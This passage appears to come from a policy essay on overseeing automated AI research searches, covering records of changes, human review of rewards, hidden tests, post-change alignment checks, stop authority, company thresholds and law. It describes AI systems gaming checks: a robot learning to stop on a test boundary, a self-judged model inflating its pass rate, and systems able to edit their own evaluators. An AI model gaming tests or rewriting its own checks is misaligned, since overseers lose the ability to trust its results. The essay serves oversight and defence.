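| Proposals tested since the last accepted change | 40 |
| Approved by | Name of a person, or "automatic" |

The number of proposals matters because the more the company tries, the better the best one is likely to look by luck. If each score has a random error of about one point, the best of 40 worthless proposals will seem to gain about 2.2 points, nearly as much as the bonus did. The company should rerun both versions before trusting the gain. In this case the gain is real, because the model no longer wastes steps.

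The record also has to cover changes to how the system is scored. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. A rising score may then mean only that the test got easier. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend recording what changed, why, who authorized it, and how the system scored before and after on a fixed reference. They would also record human repairs. In one robotics project, people made about two repairs to the surrounding software for every skill the system accepted, and a reader who didn't know this would overestimate what the search could do alone.

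Research groups keep parts of such a record. Tang and colleagues counted AutoRL's proposals, accepted changes and withdrawals. Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log all their computing work in a database, with the chip-hours and other details of each job. The database is meant to let outsiders verify a slowdown in capabilities research, but a company could add the reward version and the deciding score to each entry. This would take little work, since agents already make their changes in code and a program can save every version, but people would need more time to read the record.

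### Review that depends on what changes

A program could approve a change to the number of layers, but a person should review changes to rewards, training data or update rules before they take effect, because these can alter what a model learns to pursue. If the search proposes a reward bonus, for example, the reviewer would ask which behavior it rewards and whether that behavior could do harm in situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

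Settings that control how far ahead a model plans and any procedure that copies trained weights also belong in the stricter group, because both can reveal a hidden incentive without any change to the reward.

People still do much of this work at AI companies. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026, observes that they set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But their share is falling. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. In AutoRL, an agent makes the final decision, so no person has to approve a new reward.

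Human review is practical if it covers only accepted changes of the riskier kinds. AutoRL applied 20 changes in the longest run described, which would take 20 hours to review at an hour each. Reviewing each of the roughly 10,000 runs by Prime Intellect's agents for even ten minutes would take almost 1,700 hours, most of it wasted on failed experiments with numerical settings.

### Tests outside the search's reach

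The company also needs tests that the search can't read, change or learn from, as with any safety test used to select setups. For the bonus, such a test could pair unclear assignments with a simulated user who knows which files matter.

New assignments aren't enough if the same kind of grader judges them. Suppose a language model scores the coding model's work and prefers confident answers. The bonus makes answers more confident, which raises the score without making the work better. A second grader may share this preference. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write the resulting error as:

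measured gain − true gain = λ × (increase in the first grader's bias)

Here λ is the extent to which the second grader shares the first one's bias. If confident wording adds six points to the first grader's score and λ is 0.5, the hidden test overstates the gain by three points on average.

In one experiment, a model trained on its own judgments, and the share of answers its judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that exactly matched the correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. A program that checks whether the user's files survived would be a better grader for the bonus, because wording can't affect its result.

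A flawed program can mislead a search as well. The robotics project accepted a new skill only after it had passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching used a spherical boundary, and the robot learned to stop exactly on it. Someone has to look at what the system does from time to time, however many tests it passes.

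Anthropic comes close to meeting this requirement by keeping some audits separate from its day-to-day tests, although its researchers still act on the audit results. The main drawback is that developers must keep writing new tests as the old ones influence training. A stricter rule for accepting changes can make a test last longer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite experiments with a rule called REUSE, which allows for repeated use of the same test data. It reduced the share of false acceptances to zero, from as much as 20.7% under other rules.

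### Checks after each accepted change

A search may build a model through a long series of setups, and problems can enter at any point. ECG-RSI, another system in the census, steadily reduced its error rate on the data that guided it, from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. But its average gain on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores fell on three of them. Only ten of the 90 studies reported scores on both the guiding data and outside benchmarks for the same rounds, so most could not have revealed this pattern.

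An alignment check after each accepted change would help a developer find the cause of a problem. Suppose the coding model used to ask a question in 40% of unclear assignments and now does so in 9%. If the company checks immediately after adding the bonus, it can start by examining the bonus. If it checks only before release, after 20 accepted changes, it may need about five more training runs to find the cause, even if each run lets it rule out half of the remaining changes. That estimate assumes that one change is responsible, but several may have combined to cause the drop.

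These checks needn't repeat the full release tests. A short audit after each accepted change and a longer one at fixed intervals would take much less work, and far fewer changes are accepted than proposed. The results should go to people. If the agent also needs to know the outcome, it can be told only whether each change passed or failed, which over 20 changes reveals at most 20 bits about the tests.

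In October 2026, OpenAI said that it monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This covers the period in which a new reward takes effect, which a test before release does not. But monitoring for misconduct can miss changed habits, which need a separate test. If a coding model has stopped asking questions, each episode may look fine on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares the model's behavior before and after the change.

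### Designs that people can inspect

The reviewer could evaluate the bonus because it was one line of code. If the agent had trained a small neural network to score the model's work, the network might have rewarded the same behavior, and no one could have told by reading it. A company can require agents to write rewards as short programs, and to keep a model's reasoning readable unless a person approves an exception.

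Readable code can still be hard to understand, as Srikanth and colleagues found with their improved agents. An agent should therefore have to give an explanation of each change that a developer can test. For example, the agent said that the bonus helps because questions use up steps. If so, the benefit should disappear on a version of the benchmark where questions don't use up steps. Developers can also remove accepted changes one at a time and delete those that make no difference, though this requires an additional training run for each change.

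Requiring simpler designs could reduce performance, though perhaps not by much. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's search for alignment methods, the more complicated methods did not reliably score better than simpler ones from the same stage. When two setups score within the margin of error, a search could choose the simpler one. The loss would be greater if the best available architecture reasoned without text, and a company would then have to decide how much capability to give up.

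### Authority to stop a search

Someone must be able to act on a bad result. The model has already learned to guess, and removing the bonus changes only future training. The company therefore needs to stop the run, return to weights it saved before the bonus took effect, and decide whether the agent may propose rewards again. The success of the person who decides shouldn't depend on the benchmark score.

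Stopping a search costs little compared with running it. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 idle chips cost $48,000 a day, and the company can usually use them for other work. A company in a close race may care more about the lost time.

Developers can stop their own runs today, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. The project aims to work out these thresholds, and procedures for raising an alarm, with developers, evaluators and governments. Political leaders have so far endorsed the general principle of human control. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on the day AISI published its primer that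 "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

### Company thresholds and outside assessments

Anthropic has its own threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described the speedup of its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above twofold. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

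In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

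A threshold that can be triggered by expected progress gives people more time to prepare than one that requires proof. But a measure of research speed doesn't distinguish between kinds of search. An agent that makes chip code run faster could speed up research a lot without affecting what models pursue, while an agent that slowly rewrites rewards could change models' goals but speed up research very little. To oversee outer loops, a company would need a second threshold for what its agents may change without approval.

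METR's separate assessment of the acceleration suggests how much work it would take for outsiders to check such a threshold. Bot Mutiny reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which supplied free use of its models. A similar team could compare a company's record of a search with its code and rerun some of the hidden tests.

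Secrecy limits what the public learns from such work. Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

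Companies have good reason to keep successful rewards and training methods from competitors. Oversight can accommodate this because only an assessor needs the full record of a search. The public needs to know which of the company's claims the assessor checked and how certain the conclusions are. Anthropic's August report stated that the factor was below two, but not how close to two the company thought it was.

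### Legal duties

These arrangements depend largely on companies' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but says the institute wants to contribute to best practice, not to impose requirements.

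California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state summaries of these assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't specifically require a record of what an automated search may change. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess severe risks during development as well as at release. The AI Act, the law behind the code, mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear how it applies to a model that never leaves the company.

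CSET found that outside knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, and that existing benchmarks are insufficient for tracking it. More reporting wouldn't settle every dispute, because the experts at CSET's workshop started from different assumptions about how AI research works and might interpret the same new data differently. Records of particular searches would be easier to interpret than forecasts of the overall pace of progress, since people could use them to answer narrow questions, such as whether a person approved a change to the reward.

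### Keeping up with the agents

Speed may be the hardest objection to answer. AISI warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safety measures. It also observes that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next.

Five reviewers who spend an hour on each change can handle about 200 changes in a 40-hour week, enough for ten searches that each accept 20 changes, as AutoRL did. A company that runs 100 such searches a week needs 50 reviewers or has to let most changes through unread. It could give the reviews to AI systems, but these may miss the same problems as the proposing agent, especially if both run on the same model. They would be most useful for sorting changes by risk, with people checking a random sample of those marked as safe.

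The company could also limit how many changes to rewards and data it accepts each week, while letting agents tune layers and learning rates freely. This would slow only the part of the search that can most easily give a model new goals. A competitor without such a limit might find better rewards sooner, so companies would have more reason to adopt one if others did the same and outsiders could verify compliance.
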